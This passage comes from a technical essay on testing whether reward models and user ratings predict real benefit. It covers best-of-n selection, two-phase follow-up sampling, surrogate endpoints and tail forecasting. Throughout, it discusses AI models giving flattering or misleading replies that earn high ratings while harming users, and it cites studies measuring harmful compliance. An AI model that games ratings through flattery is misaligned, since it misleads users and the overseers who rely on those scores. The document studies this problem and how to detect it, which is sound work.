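The table shows that a developer couldn't have used accuracy to distinguish between these reward models as well as they would need to. It doesn't show that accuracy is useless, because all 13 models were between 78% and 86% accurate, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. It also can't show that harm-aware accuracy is better, because with only 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

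As the last column shows, the reward model that gave OLMo its largest gain badly damaged the smaller Llama model, even though its accuracy on the same comparisons was unchanged. When a GPT model compared the damaged Llama's answers with those from before training, it preferred the new answer less than 1% of the time. Agreement between a proxy and the truth therefore depends on more than the proxy, and a developer can't assume that a result from one assistant holds for another. The choice of prompts also matters, since accuracy predicted the results even less well when Shang and colleagues measured it on a public benchmark instead of the prompts used in training.

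### When rare responses matter

Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on improbable responses have a negligible effect on a training run of limited length. The case for studying the top fraction still holds, because best-of-1,000 treats rare responses differently from such a training run and selects for those that occur once in a thousand.

If a model gives a certain kind of misleading reply once in 10,000 responses, and that kind of reply outscores everything else, best-of-1,000 would pick it for nearly one prompt in ten, and best-of-60,000 for almost all of them. Reinforcement learning reinforces a reply in proportion to how often the model already gives it. The runs by Shang and colleagues drew about 78,000 responses each, so such a reply would turn up about eight times, too rarely to influence training much at first.

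The guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on. When the vectors representing the responses have length 1, the rare responses' combined starting share must be below a limit that shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 for each unit of training time. With the largest possible scoring error, keeping the trained model within 5 percentage points of where error-free scores would have taken it requires a starting share below one in 440,000 for one unit of training time and below one in ten billion for two. The proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt, and real training may tolerate a larger share. Because the limit applies to all the affected responses combined, a habit such as flattery can exceed it even though any particular long text is improbable. Flattery can run through thousands of texts, and at a combined share of 0.5% it would appear about 390 times in the same run.

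A developer planning a short run of reinforcement learning can leave out kinds of response that the run is unlikely to sample, but a developer using best-of-n has to cover any kind that makes up a share of the model's responses near 1/n or above. Long runs with a weak penalty come closer to the formula of Zhang and colleagues, which describes training carried to its end point and gives exponentially more weight to responses with higher scores, however rare they were at the start. The shares also change during training, so a kind of response that was too rare to matter in the first week may matter by the third.

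Wahi compares the methods in a small calculation with five possible responses and true scores between 0 and 0.9. One scorer overrates two poor responses that together make up 4% of the model's output. The other overrates a useless response that the model gives half the time. The table shows the average true score under each. The best-of-4 and best-of-100 figures follow from the same numbers.

| Method | Rare responses overrated | Common response overrated |
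|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Strong reweighting towards high scores, a stand-in for training | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Limited shift in one direction, a stand-in for a new prompt | 0.60 | 0.04 |

When the overrated response is common, every method does damage immediately, and an ordinary sample of responses would reveal the problem. When it is rare, light optimization helps, but heavy selection erases the gain. The stand-in for a new prompt does well in the first column largely because Wahi limits how far it can move. He ran no language models for this paper, and he argues against ranking the methods by risk. In another of his examples, a shift of 0.28 nats cuts an overrated response's share from 33% to 15%, while a shift of 0.013 nats raises it to 40%.

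Many products combine these methods, which multiplies the risks. If a new system prompt raises the share of a top-scoring misleading reply from 0.1% to 2%, best-of-16 will choose it 28% of the time instead of 1.6%. The KL limit for best-of-16 does not reflect this change, because it is measured from the model with the new prompt. A study done under the old prompt would therefore have sampled responses from the wrong distribution.

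## Sampling top-rated responses and following up their outcomes

The simplest study design is to pick responses at random, record their ratings and later ask people how things turned out. This yields very few top-rated responses: a random sample of 400 would include only about four from the top 1% by rating. In the earlier example, 0.5% of responses please people and mislead them, so the sample would contain about two of these, with a 13% chance (0.995⁴⁰⁰) of containing none.

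The true average benefit in that top 1% is 0.29. Nearly half of the responses there have a benefit of −2 and the rest average about 2.3, so benefits have a standard deviation of about 2.2. The average of four of them has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of 2.2/√4, or 1.1, so any result between about −1.9 and 2.5 would be unsurprising. That range includes 2.13, the average if no responses were misleading, so the study couldn't distinguish this top 1% from one without misleading responses. To get 200 outcomes from the top 1% by random sampling, the developer would have to follow up 20,000 people.

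### Rating many responses and following up a few

Ratings are easier to collect than outcomes, so a developer can collect many ratings and use them to choose which responses to follow up. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling. In the first phase, the developer collects ratings for, say, 40,000 responses. It subtracts each prompt's average rating, so that answers to easy questions don't fill the top bands, and sorts the responses into bands by their adjusted ratings. In the second phase, it draws a set number of responses at random from each band and follows up only those.

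The table applies this to the example. The last two columns compare the standard error of average benefit in each band under the two designs, both with 400 follow-ups.

| Band | Rated | Followed up | Chance of follow-up | Average benefit | Standard error, two-phase | Standard error, random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 90% | 36,000 | 100 | 1 in 360 | −0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Next 9% | 3,600 | 100 | 1 in 36 | 1.36 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
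| Top 1% | 400 | 200 | 1 in 2 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 1.1 |

The standard error in the top 1% falls from 1.1 to 0.16, small enough to rule out the healthy value of 2.13, but the estimate for the bottom 90% becomes somewhat less precise.

The developer has to record each response's chance of follow-up. Half of the 400 outcomes come from a band that contains 1% of responses, so their plain average would be about 0.45, although the average response has a benefit of −0.01. Weighting each outcome by the inverse of its recorded chance corrects this. No weight can correct for responses that someone chose because they looked interesting, since nobody knows what chance they had. Every band also needs some chance of follow-up, or the study will have no information about it.

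The number of responses rated in the first phase limits how far up the scale the study can reach. The top 0.1% of 40,000 responses is only 40, and even following up all of them gives a standard error of about 0.38. To follow up 200 from the top 0.1%, the developer would need ratings for at least 200,000 responses. These ratings could come from a reward model if the planned training optimizes that model's scores.

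### Dividing the follow-ups between bands

How to split the 400 follow-ups depends on what the developer wants to estimate. If a band has weight w in that estimate and benefit within the band has standard deviation s, then with m follow-ups the band contributes w²s²/m to the variance of the estimate. For a fixed total number of follow-ups, the variance is smallest when m is proportional to w × s, which is called Neyman allocation. If follow-ups cost more in some bands, the developer also divides each band's w × s by the square root of its cost per follow-up.

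To estimate the average benefit of the model's ordinary responses, each band is weighted by its share of responses, while for the benefit of best-of-n it is weighted by the chance that best-of-n picks from it. The next table shows the resulting split of 400 follow-ups, assuming every response within a band is equally likely to be picked.

| What the developer wants to estimate | Bottom 90% | Next 9% | Top 1% |
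|---|---|---|---|
| Average benefit of ordinary responses | 363 | 27 | 10 |
| Benefit of best-of-16 | 71 | 191 | 138 |
| Benefit of best-of-100 | 0 | 61 | 339 |

A textbook allocation for estimating the overall average puts only ten follow-ups in the top 1%, so a developer can estimate that average efficiently and still learn almost nothing about optimization. The split of 100, 100 and 200 in the first table is a reasonable compromise for estimating both best-of-16 and best-of-100. Its standard error is about 13% larger than the best possible for best-of-16 and 24% larger for best-of-100.

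The formula requires standard deviations that the developer doesn't know in advance. A developer who assumed that ratings contain only harmless noise would estimate the top 1%'s standard deviation at 0.65 instead of 2.2, and the best-of-100 design would then assign that band about 250 follow-ups instead of 339. It is safer to follow up about 30 responses from each band first, use them to estimate the standard deviations, and then allocate the remaining follow-ups. A much wider spread of outcomes in the top band than in the middle is an early sign that the top band mixes two kinds of response.

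### Reaching responses the model seldom gives

Training may favour responses so rare that even 40,000 ratings would include few of them. There are three ways to collect more of these responses, each with its own gaps.

The first method is best-of-n sampling. If the developer plans to use it in the product, it gives exactly the responses people would receive. Sharma and colleagues tested their preference model this way, drawing 32 responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Harder selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. But best-of-32 moves a model at most 2.5 nats from its original distribution, so the test doesn't show what selection beyond that would do. Each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws, and the method will usually miss any kind of response much rarer than one in n. It also can't find responses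 that reinforcement learning builds up over many rounds.

The second way is to train a small pilot model on the ratings and sample from it. The pilot produces more of the responses that the planned training favours, and its samples can also be used to estimate how common those responses were before training. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, called importance sampling, to measure how often models comply with harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when asked once for its most probable reply. When given each request 10,000 times, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

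To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling and gave matching estimates, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000.

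The same arithmetic works for a pilot model. Suppose it gives a certain kind of flattering reply once in 20 responses, and the starting model does so once in 10,000. Then 400 responses sampled from the pilot include about 20 flattering replies, each counting as 1/500 of a response. A random sample of 400 from the starting model has a 4% chance of including at least one.

The weights are reliable only if the pilot can produce every response that the starting model can, and if no weight is enormous. In long texts, small differences in probability multiply. If the pilot makes each of a reply's 500 word fragments 1% more probable, the whole reply becomes about 145 times as probable. Angell and colleagues limit the problem by blending the two models' probabilities at each word fragment. A developer can also flip a coin for each response to decide which model to sample it from. No weight can then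 exceed 2, because the mixture gives every response at least half its probability under the starting model.

During longer training, a model may learn ways to raise the score that it did not learn in a short pilot, and a second pilot might produce different ones from the first. The developer should therefore repeat the sampling as the full run proceeds.

The third way is directed search, in which a person or another model looks for responses that score highly and might do harm. To find prompts this way, Sharma and colleagues generated 3,600 candidates, sampled replies from a model whose instructions encouraged disempowering behaviour, and kept the 360 prompts that produced it most often. Search is the quickest way to find bad responses, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

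A response found by search may never occur in training. If a kind of reply has a one-in-a-million probability and the run draws 100,000 responses, there is about a 90% chance that it never appears, unless training first makes it more common. The developer should therefore leave responses found by search out of the estimate of average benefit. They are more useful as a list of things to look for in the pilot model's output.

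The developer can also estimate how likely a behaviour it searched for is. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the chance that each test prompt would elicit a behaviour, fitted a line to a transformed version of the ten highest chances, and extended it to much larger sets of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Because the method relies on only ten values, the forecast can change a lot with the choice of test prompts. The method also assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts, and it describes a fixed model, so it wouldn't reflect changes during training.

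### Why people should receive responses at random

In a deployed product, the response depends on what the person wrote. Sharma and colleagues found that people with distorted beliefs often asked for validation, which the assistant then gave. Someone who writes "I was right, wasn't I?" is more likely to get a flattering reply and may also be likely to have a worse month whatever the assistant writes. If the developer only compares people who received flattering replies with people who did not, it can't separate the effect of the reply from differences that already existed between the two groups.

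Adjusting for known differences between people often isn't enough. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop of 26 experts on experiments at online platforms, cites a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora. In that experiment, a wide range of non-randomised statistical methods often misestimated the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

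For questions that many people share, the developer can prepare a few responses from different bands and assign them at random. Liang and colleagues did something similar with human shoppers: 20 people faced each scenario, with ten randomly assigned to each chatbot. People rarely share the same personal problem, so for personal advice the developer can generate many responses to each person's question, score them with a reward model, and pick one at random to show them. Top-scoring responses can have a higher chance of being picked, as long as the developer records the probabilities. The second phase of sampling then happens before anyone reads a response, so the developer doesn't have to follow up thousands of responses it doesn't need.

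Assigning responses by lottery makes the response independent of the person, but the person's rating and outcome can still share a cause. Suppose half the variance in ratings comes from how appealing the response is, half the variance in outcomes comes from what the response did, and the other half of each comes from the reader's mood that month. Suppose also that a response's appeal is unrelated to its effect. Ratings and outcomes will then correlate at 0.5. Best-of-100 sampling would not improve outcomes, although a developer would expect a gain of 0.5 × 2.51, or about 1.25 standard deviations. The correlation comes entirely from the reader's mood, which training cannot choose.

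In *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem at streaming services. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so predictions based on viewing overestimate how much a change will help retention.

### A second reader

The developer can remove the effect of the shared mood by asking a second person, chosen at random, to rate the same response without knowing how it turned out. The second person's mood is unrelated to the first person's outcome, so in the example above the correlation between the second rating and the outcome would be zero, which correctly predicts that training won't help.

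Bibaut and colleagues use a similar method across many past experiments. They split the people in each group of an experiment into parts, and compare the short-term measure in some parts with the long-term outcome in the others, so one person's individual differences can affect only one side of the comparison. To apply this to ratings, the developer would split the people who received each kind of response in half, and compare the average rating from one half with the average outcome in the other. The method needs many experiments, and it assumes that the short-term measures together capture how each change affects the long-term outcome.

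A second reader's rating helps identify the kind of error in the first. On the earlier 100-point scale, a response rated 80 has an expected benefit of 72.8. If the error is entirely specific to the first reader, second ratings of such responses will average 72.8. If it comes entirely from the response, as with persuasive but wrong advice, they will average 80. If the error is half of each, they will average 76.4. The drop from the first rating to the second measures the error that varies between readers, and any further drop from the second rating to benefit measures the error they share. Shared error is the greater concern because collecting more ratings doesn't remove it, and only outcomes can reveal it.

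### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial uses a quick measurement, called a surrogate end point, in place of a slow one. For example, an irregular heartbeat might be a surrogate for death from heart disease. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed that a treatment can make the true outcome worse even when it improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the true outcome. They call this the surrogate paradox.

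The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and drugs could suppress those beats. The trial gave 2,309 patients one of three drugs. The drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the trial randomly assigned these patients to stay on it or take a placebo. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) covers two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, over an average of ten months of follow-up.

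| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat, or cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The drugs raised the risk of death about 2.5 times, and the trial stopped giving them. According to Journal Watch, the final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Every patient in the comparison had already responded well on the surrogate, so CAST resembles a study of top-rated responses. A doctor who saw only the treated patients would have seen a steadier heartbeat in all of them and 92% alive after ten months, and could not have detected the harm without comparing them to the placebo group.

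*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways the surrogate paradox can arise, all of which could affect ratings. A response may harm the person in a way unrelated to how much they liked it. For instance, encouragement may help someone act on a bad plan. The rating and the outcome may also share a cause, such as mood. Or the response may please one group and harm another. If a new style of reply raises ratings by 0.5 for 80% of people without affecting their benefit, and lowers ratings by 0.2 and benefit by 1 for the other 20%, average ratings rise by 0.36 while average benefit falls by 0.2.

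*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes how a drug can kill some patients even if it prevents strokes in everyone and preventing strokes lengthens everyone's life. Averages can hide this harm, so a developer should report the share of people who ended up worse off as well as the average benefit.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives conditions that rule out the paradox and researchers can test using only observed data. To apply such conditions to ratings, a developer would first need outcomes for a sample of responses.

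Shafie Khorassani and colleagues also use past trials to estimate the chance that a treatment will move the surrogate and the outcome in opposite directions. That chance depends on the typical size of the effects as well as their correlation. If a developer's past changes to its assistant had effects on ratings and benefit that averaged zero and correlated at 0.8, about one change in five moved the two in opposite directions. If most changes had been large improvements on both measures, the chance would be much smaller, even with a weaker correlation.

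### How long to wait

In industry experiments, short-term and long-term effects usually point the same way. Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop considered reversals rare, and the group agreed that published work probably overstates how common they are because they make interesting papers. Across 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks matched those made after two months 95% of the time. However, these platforms mostly measure engagement and revenue, which are not the same as benefit to the user.

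Participants named content quality as one of the areas where reversals are more common. Facebook turned off the parts of its ranking formula that reduced clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. Those users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Like clickbait, flattering advice gets a good response at first, so the low overall rate of reversals is weak reassurance about training on ratings.

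Effects can also build slowly. The workshop's participants reported that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily use can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effects of advice grew at that rate, a follow-up at three weeks would capture less than 40% of their final size. A developer can ask everyone in the second phase at three weeks and a random subset again at six months, also recording each person's chance of being selected for the second follow-up.

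### Missing ratings and missing outcomes

Most people don't rate responses, and those who do aren't a random selection. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that Sharma and colleagues analysed may over-represent problematic conversations. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and the data don't show how the same person would have rated a different reply. If only 5% of 40,000 responses get a rating, the top 1% of rated responses is 20 responses, which may not be typical of what people would rate highest.

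Unrated responses may well be most of what people receive, so leaving them out would limit the study to people who like giving feedback. A developer has two good ways to include them. It can ask a random sample of people to rate a response before they continue, which gives ratings from people who wouldn't normally rate. Or it can treat unrated responses as another band and follow up some of them, each selected with a known probability.

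Missing outcomes are a harder problem, because whether someone answers the follow-up may depend on how things went. The woman who lost her job after threatening to quit may not want to fill in a survey about it. Suppose the developer contacts 200 people who received responses from the top 1% in the example. If 85% of those with ordinary responses reply but only 40% of those with misleading ones do, about 128 people reply, and their average benefit is 1.05 instead of the true 0.29. The standard error is 0.18, so the true value is well outside the margin of error. A larger study with the same reply rates would have a smaller standard error but the same bias.

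The developer can calculate how much the 72 missing people could change the average. If all of them had a benefit of −2, the average for the full 200 would be −0.05, and if all had a benefit of 2.3, it would be 1.5. This range is wide, but it doesn't depend on guesses about why people didn't reply. To narrow it, the developer can choose 24 of the 72 at random and try much harder to reach them, for example by phone or with payment. Each of the 24 then represents three missing people. If the developer reaches all 24, the expected average returns to 0.29.

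Follow-up questions should ask for facts where possible, such as whether the person still has the job. Sharma and colleagues could detect harm only when people expressed it in the same conversation, and most of the people who appeared to have acted on false beliefs still held them. Conversations where people had adopted false beliefs also had a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Asking people whether the advice was good would therefore miss some of the worst cases and repeat the error in the ratings.

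### Responses that may do harm

The responses most worth studying are the ones the developer suspects are harmful, but it shouldn't knowingly give people advice that might lead them to lose a job or a relationship. Randomly assigning responses is easier to justify when the developer doesn't know which response is better and the assistant already gives both. Following up people who would have received a response anyway exposes nobody to additional risk, but the developer then has to act on what it learns.

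When neither condition applies, the developer can use a substitute for the real outcome. Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes because of what they call the "material and ethical difficulties" of exposing real people to real consequences. Reversible choices, like the returnable purchases in their study with human participants, let people make real decisions without lasting damage, but few important decisions are reversible. Simulation covers more kinds of decision, but a simulator that is wrong about how bosses react to threats will predict the wrong outcome for every reply that recommends threatening a boss. The developer can check the simulator against the real outcomes of ordinary responses, which are safe to collect.

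Large harms can also be detected with few people. In the example, ordinary responses rated 3 have an average benefit of 2.4 and misleading ones have a benefit of −2, so ten people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Real outcomes would be noisier, but the developer can still start with a small group, work upwards from the middle of the rating scale, and decide beforehand what result will stop the study. The CAST investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms when the excess deaths appeared, before the whole trial had finished.

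## Testing whether benefit falls away at the top

When the follow-up ends, the developer in the running example has ratings for 40,000 responses and outcomes for 400 of them: 100 from the bottom 90% by rating, 100 from the next 9% and 200 from the top 1%. The developer then has to estimate how benefit changes with the rating and decide whether benefit in the top 1% falls short by more than ordinary rating noise would explain.

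### The benefit curve

The developer starts by estimating average benefit in each band. Each outcome counts in proportion to the inverse of its chance of follow-up, so that it stands for all the responses it was drawn from. If bᵢ is the benefit of response i and πᵢ its chance of follow-up, then

average benefit = Σ(bᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ(1 / πᵢ).

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. The weights cancel within a band, where every response had the same chance of being sampled, but they matter when an average spans several bands. In the top 10%, each outcome from the next-9% band stands for 36 responses and each outcome from the top 1% stands for two. The correct, weighted average is 1.25. A plain average of the same 300 outcomes would be 0.65, because two thirds of them come from the top 1%, the worst part of the range.

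The score that determines a response's band should be either the one training will use or a second reader's rating, so that one person's mood can't affect both the score and the outcome.

Each point on the curve also needs a confidence interval, and the usual formula gives one that is too narrow. It assumes the 200 outcomes in the top band are independent, but several may come from answers to the same prompt and share its difficulty. Suppose the 200 come from 50 prompts with four answers each, and outcomes for the same prompt correlate at 0.3. The variance of the average is then 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times what the formula gives, and the standard error rises from 0.16 to about 0.22.

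One remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The developer draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the outcomes for each prompt drawn, recalculates the curve, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If some people also contributed several outcomes, the developer can calculate one variance clustered by prompt, one clustered by person, and one that treats every outcome as independent. Adding the first two variances and subtracting the third accounts for outcomes that share a prompt or a person.

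### What best-of-n would deliver

The same 400 outcomes can be used to estimate how much people would gain from best-of-n, for any n the data can support. Let vᵢ be the share of responses rated higher than response i, after subtracting each prompt's average rating. Best-of-n picks a response at that position n(1 − vᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ times as often as the starting model produces it. Multiplying this factor by 1/πᵢ gives each outcome's weight, and the weighted average of the outcomes is the estimate. For n = 100, the factor is about 91 for a response with 0.1% of the others rated above it and 0.6 for one with 5% above it.

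The table shows the true benefit in the example and the approximate precision with which 400 follow-ups would estimate it, assuming independent outcomes.

| n | Expected benefit | Standard error | Range covering about 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.64 to 0.90 |
| 16 | 1.16 | 0.06 | 1.03 to 1.29 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.40 to 0.98 |
| 1,000 | −0.11 | 0.39 | −0.9 to 0.7 |

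The drop between best-of-16 and best-of-100 is roughly four times its standard error, so this study would very probably detect it. The study could not determine whether best-of-1,000 helps or harms people, because nearly all the weight in that estimate falls on a few dozen outcomes.

Multiplying each band's average benefit by the chance that best-of-n picks from that band is simpler but less accurate. For best-of-16 it gives 0.92 instead of 1.16, because it treats the whole bottom 90% alike, while best-of-16 almost never picks from the lower half of that band.

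### Separating noise from a downturn

Top-rated responses fall short of their ratings even when the rating errors are only noise, so the developer has to compare the benefit in the top band with what noise alone would produce. The developer can predict the effect of noise by fitting a straight line to benefit against rating, using only the outcomes below the top 1% of ratings. The line's slope already includes the shortfall caused by noise, called the regressional effect.

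In the example, the average rating in the top 1% is 2.95 standard deviations above the mean. The line predicts a benefit of about 2.35 there, with a standard error of 0.15, but the actual benefit is 0.29, with a standard error of 0.16. The gap of 2.06 is more than nine times its standard error of 0.22, so noise like that seen at lower ratings can't explain it. If ratings matched benefit perfectly, the benefit would be 2.95. Of the total shortfall of 2.66, the part the line predicts, about 0.60, is regressional, and the remaining 2.06 is extremal.

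The line has to be fitted without the top band. A line fitted to all the outcomes would predict about 2.15, because the misleading responses lower the slope, which hides part of their effect. The difference is small here, but it would grow if misleading responses were more common.

A gap between the line and the top band shows that benefit has stopped keeping up with the rating, but benefit may still be rising. To test whether it has fallen, the developer compares the top 1% directly with the next 9%, which average 1.36. The average for the top 1% is 1.07 lower, with a standard error of about 0.17 on the difference, so benefit has clearly fallen in this example. If the top band had averaged 1.8, it would have been below the line but above the next 9%, and harder selection would still have helped people, though less than expected.

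Repeated ratings help explain the regressional part. If two people rate each of several hundred responses, half the average squared difference between their ratings estimates the variance of reader-specific error. On the 100-point scale, where that variance is 36, the average squared difference should be about 72. The reliability, which is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, is 0.64 when all the error is specific to readers and higher when readers share some of it. With 400 responses rated twice, the standard error of the estimated reliability is about 0.03.

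If rating errors are unrelated to benefit, the highest correlation that ratings can have with benefit is the square root of their reliability. A reliability of 0.64 therefore allows a correlation of up to 0.8. Ordinary responses in the example have that correlation, so disagreement between readers accounts for all of their regressional shortfall. If the correlation were only 0.6, part of the difference from 0.8 would probably come from errors that readers share at every level of rating. Noise in measuring outcomes would also lower the correlation, but it would not change the slope of the fitted line in the outcome's own units, so the test uses that line.

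Having new readers rate the responses again can also give a warning before any outcomes arrive. Suppose the errors on ordinary responses are specific to each reader, while the misleading responses please almost everyone. If noise were the only source of error, the top 1% would average about 1.9 on the second rating. In the example they would average about 2.4, because nearly half of them earn high ratings again. The higher average means the top 1% includes responses that people reliably like, but outcomes are still needed to tell whether those responses are misleading or unusually good advice.

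### Why correlation inside the top band is a poor test

Range restriction alone would reduce the correlation between ratings and outcomes inside the top band to about 0.38, so a low correlation there is not evidence of a problem.

A correlation of 0.38 within the top 1% is not reassuring either. Suppose there were no misleading responses, but every response in the top 1% benefited people 2 standard deviations less than the line predicts. Average benefit there would drop from 2.13 to 0.13, but the correlation would stay at 0.38, because subtracting the same amount from every outcome doesn't change a correlation. In the running example, the correlation would be about −0.23, which does look alarming, but only because the misleading responses have slightly higher ratings than the ordinary ones around them. If both groups had the same average rating, the correlation would be about 0.06, with nearly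 the same harm.

Correlations among extreme observations are also hard to estimate. Babić, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *TailCoR*, used 20 years of daily data to study how 21 stock market indexes move together in crises. In three-year windows, they had too few extreme observations to calculate the correlation among them.

### What the shape of the tails can show

Another approach uses only the ratings, which are plentiful, and asks whether they have heavy tails. Three tools are common.

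A quantile plot sorts the values and plots each one against the value expected at that rank under a reference distribution, such as a bell curve. If the data follow the reference distribution, the points lie on a straight line. If the largest values are above the line, the upper tail is heavier than the reference distribution's, and if they are below it, the tail is lighter. An exponential reference is useful because it lies on the border between heavy and light tails.

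The Hill estimator measures how heavy a power-law tail is. It divides each of the k largest values by the (k+1)th largest and averages the logarithms of the results. If the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x⁵, the estimate settles near 0.2 as k varies. For a light tail, it keeps shrinking as k decreases. An estimate at a single k can therefore mislead. A perfect bell curve gives about 0.13 for the top 1% of values and 0.08 for the top 0.1%, and a reader who saw only the first figure might take the curve for a power law. Adding ten points to every score also changes the estimate, although it has no effect on training.

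Ratings with a maximum need a different version of the estimate. For scores between 0 and 1, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) converts each score into 1/(1 − score), so 0.9 becomes 10 and 0.99 becomes 100, and then applies the Hill estimator separately to the candidate responses for each prompt. The result measures how thinly responses are spread near the maximum score, but not whether those responses were beneficial.

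The tail-dependence coefficient also uses benefit. It is the chance that a response in the top fraction by rating is also in the same top fraction by benefit, as that fraction shrinks towards zero. If rating and benefit are jointly normal, the coefficient is zero at any correlation below 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance is about 56% for the top 10%, 38% for the top 1% and 26% for the top 0.1%. Expected benefit still rises with rating throughout, so a coefficient of zero is not a sign of harm.

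The coefficient also does not measure how bad the other responses are. In the running example, the chance for the top 1% falls only from 38% to about 25%, while average benefit falls from 2.13 to 0.29. Babić and colleagues add that precise estimates need large samples, and that the theory describes the extreme limit, while any real study must stop at a finite threshold.

### Two reward models with light tails

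Kwa and colleagues applied quantile plots and the Hill estimator to scores from two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They also had Starling score 16,000 shorter texts written by Meta's Llama-7B-chat.

The Pythia scores on random tokens looked roughly bell-shaped, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. For the Llama texts, the exponential plot bent downwards and the Hill estimate never settled, both of which suggest a light tail. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a bell curve's, with one outlier on the exponential plot and a Hill estimate of about 0.20 at the highest values. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the results on the Llama texts because a chat model is a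 more realistic starting point for training than random tokens.

They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly, in case sampling had missed an extreme score. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but Llama would almost never write it. A model that used it for 1% of its responses would raise the average score by about 0.02 and diverge from Llama by 13 nats. Selecting high-scoring ordinary texts would raise the average far more for the same divergence. The search did not cover every possible sequence, and they say that stronger methods might find something worse.

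A later paper, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), also reports that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were built for. Studying heavy tails therefore required constructing heavy-tailed training signals artificially.

This is good evidence about scores, but a developer needs to know about errors in people's ratings. Kwa and colleagues treat light-tailed scores as a strong indication of light-tailed error. They accept that scores could be light-tailed while benefit and error are both heavy-tailed, but consider this unusual. It may be less unusual for advice. If a plan costs someone their savings, the loss can be enormous while the rating stays at five stars. The error, which is the rating minus the benefit, can then be as heavy-tailed as the losses even though ratings have a maximum,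 and a plot of ratings alone would not reveal this.

Light tails also don't guarantee that selection is safe. In the running example, every rating comes from one of two bell curves. A quantile plot of the 40,000 ratings would show a bump of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations between about the top 1% and the top 0.1%, then almost match a normal distribution again. A check for heavy tails would correctly find none, yet the average response in the top 0.3% does harm. Tail diagnostics are therefore most useful for checking whether to trust theorems that assume light-tailed errors. They can't replace comparing the benefit in the top band with the line.

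### Forecasting beyond the sample

A developer who plans to select harder than the study did may want to extrapolate from its results. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, uses the largest values in a sample to estimate larger ones that haven't occurred yet. Researchers have applied it to rare, harmful behaviour in language models, to estimate how bad the worst of many future prompts will be.

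In their forecasts, Jones and colleagues give each prompt the score −log(−log p), where p is the probability that the prompt elicits a given behaviour. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls almost linearly with that score at the top end, so they can fit a line to the highest few scores and extend it.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.06% chance of eliciting a flattering reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1.1% chance. These chances correspond to scores of −2.0 and −1.5, so the score rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. At one prompt in 100,000, the score would be −0.5, or a 19% chance. A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts and found none with more than a few percent chance of eliciting flattery could then expect some users to receive it routinely.

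Across evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of up to 90,000, 72% of the forecasts of the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude because some forecasts missed by much more. A bell curve fitted to all the scores had a larger average error, 2.4 orders of magnitude, and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give false reassurance.

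Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can fail even when later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. They used real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and tested it on 2,050 others from the same pool, and the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

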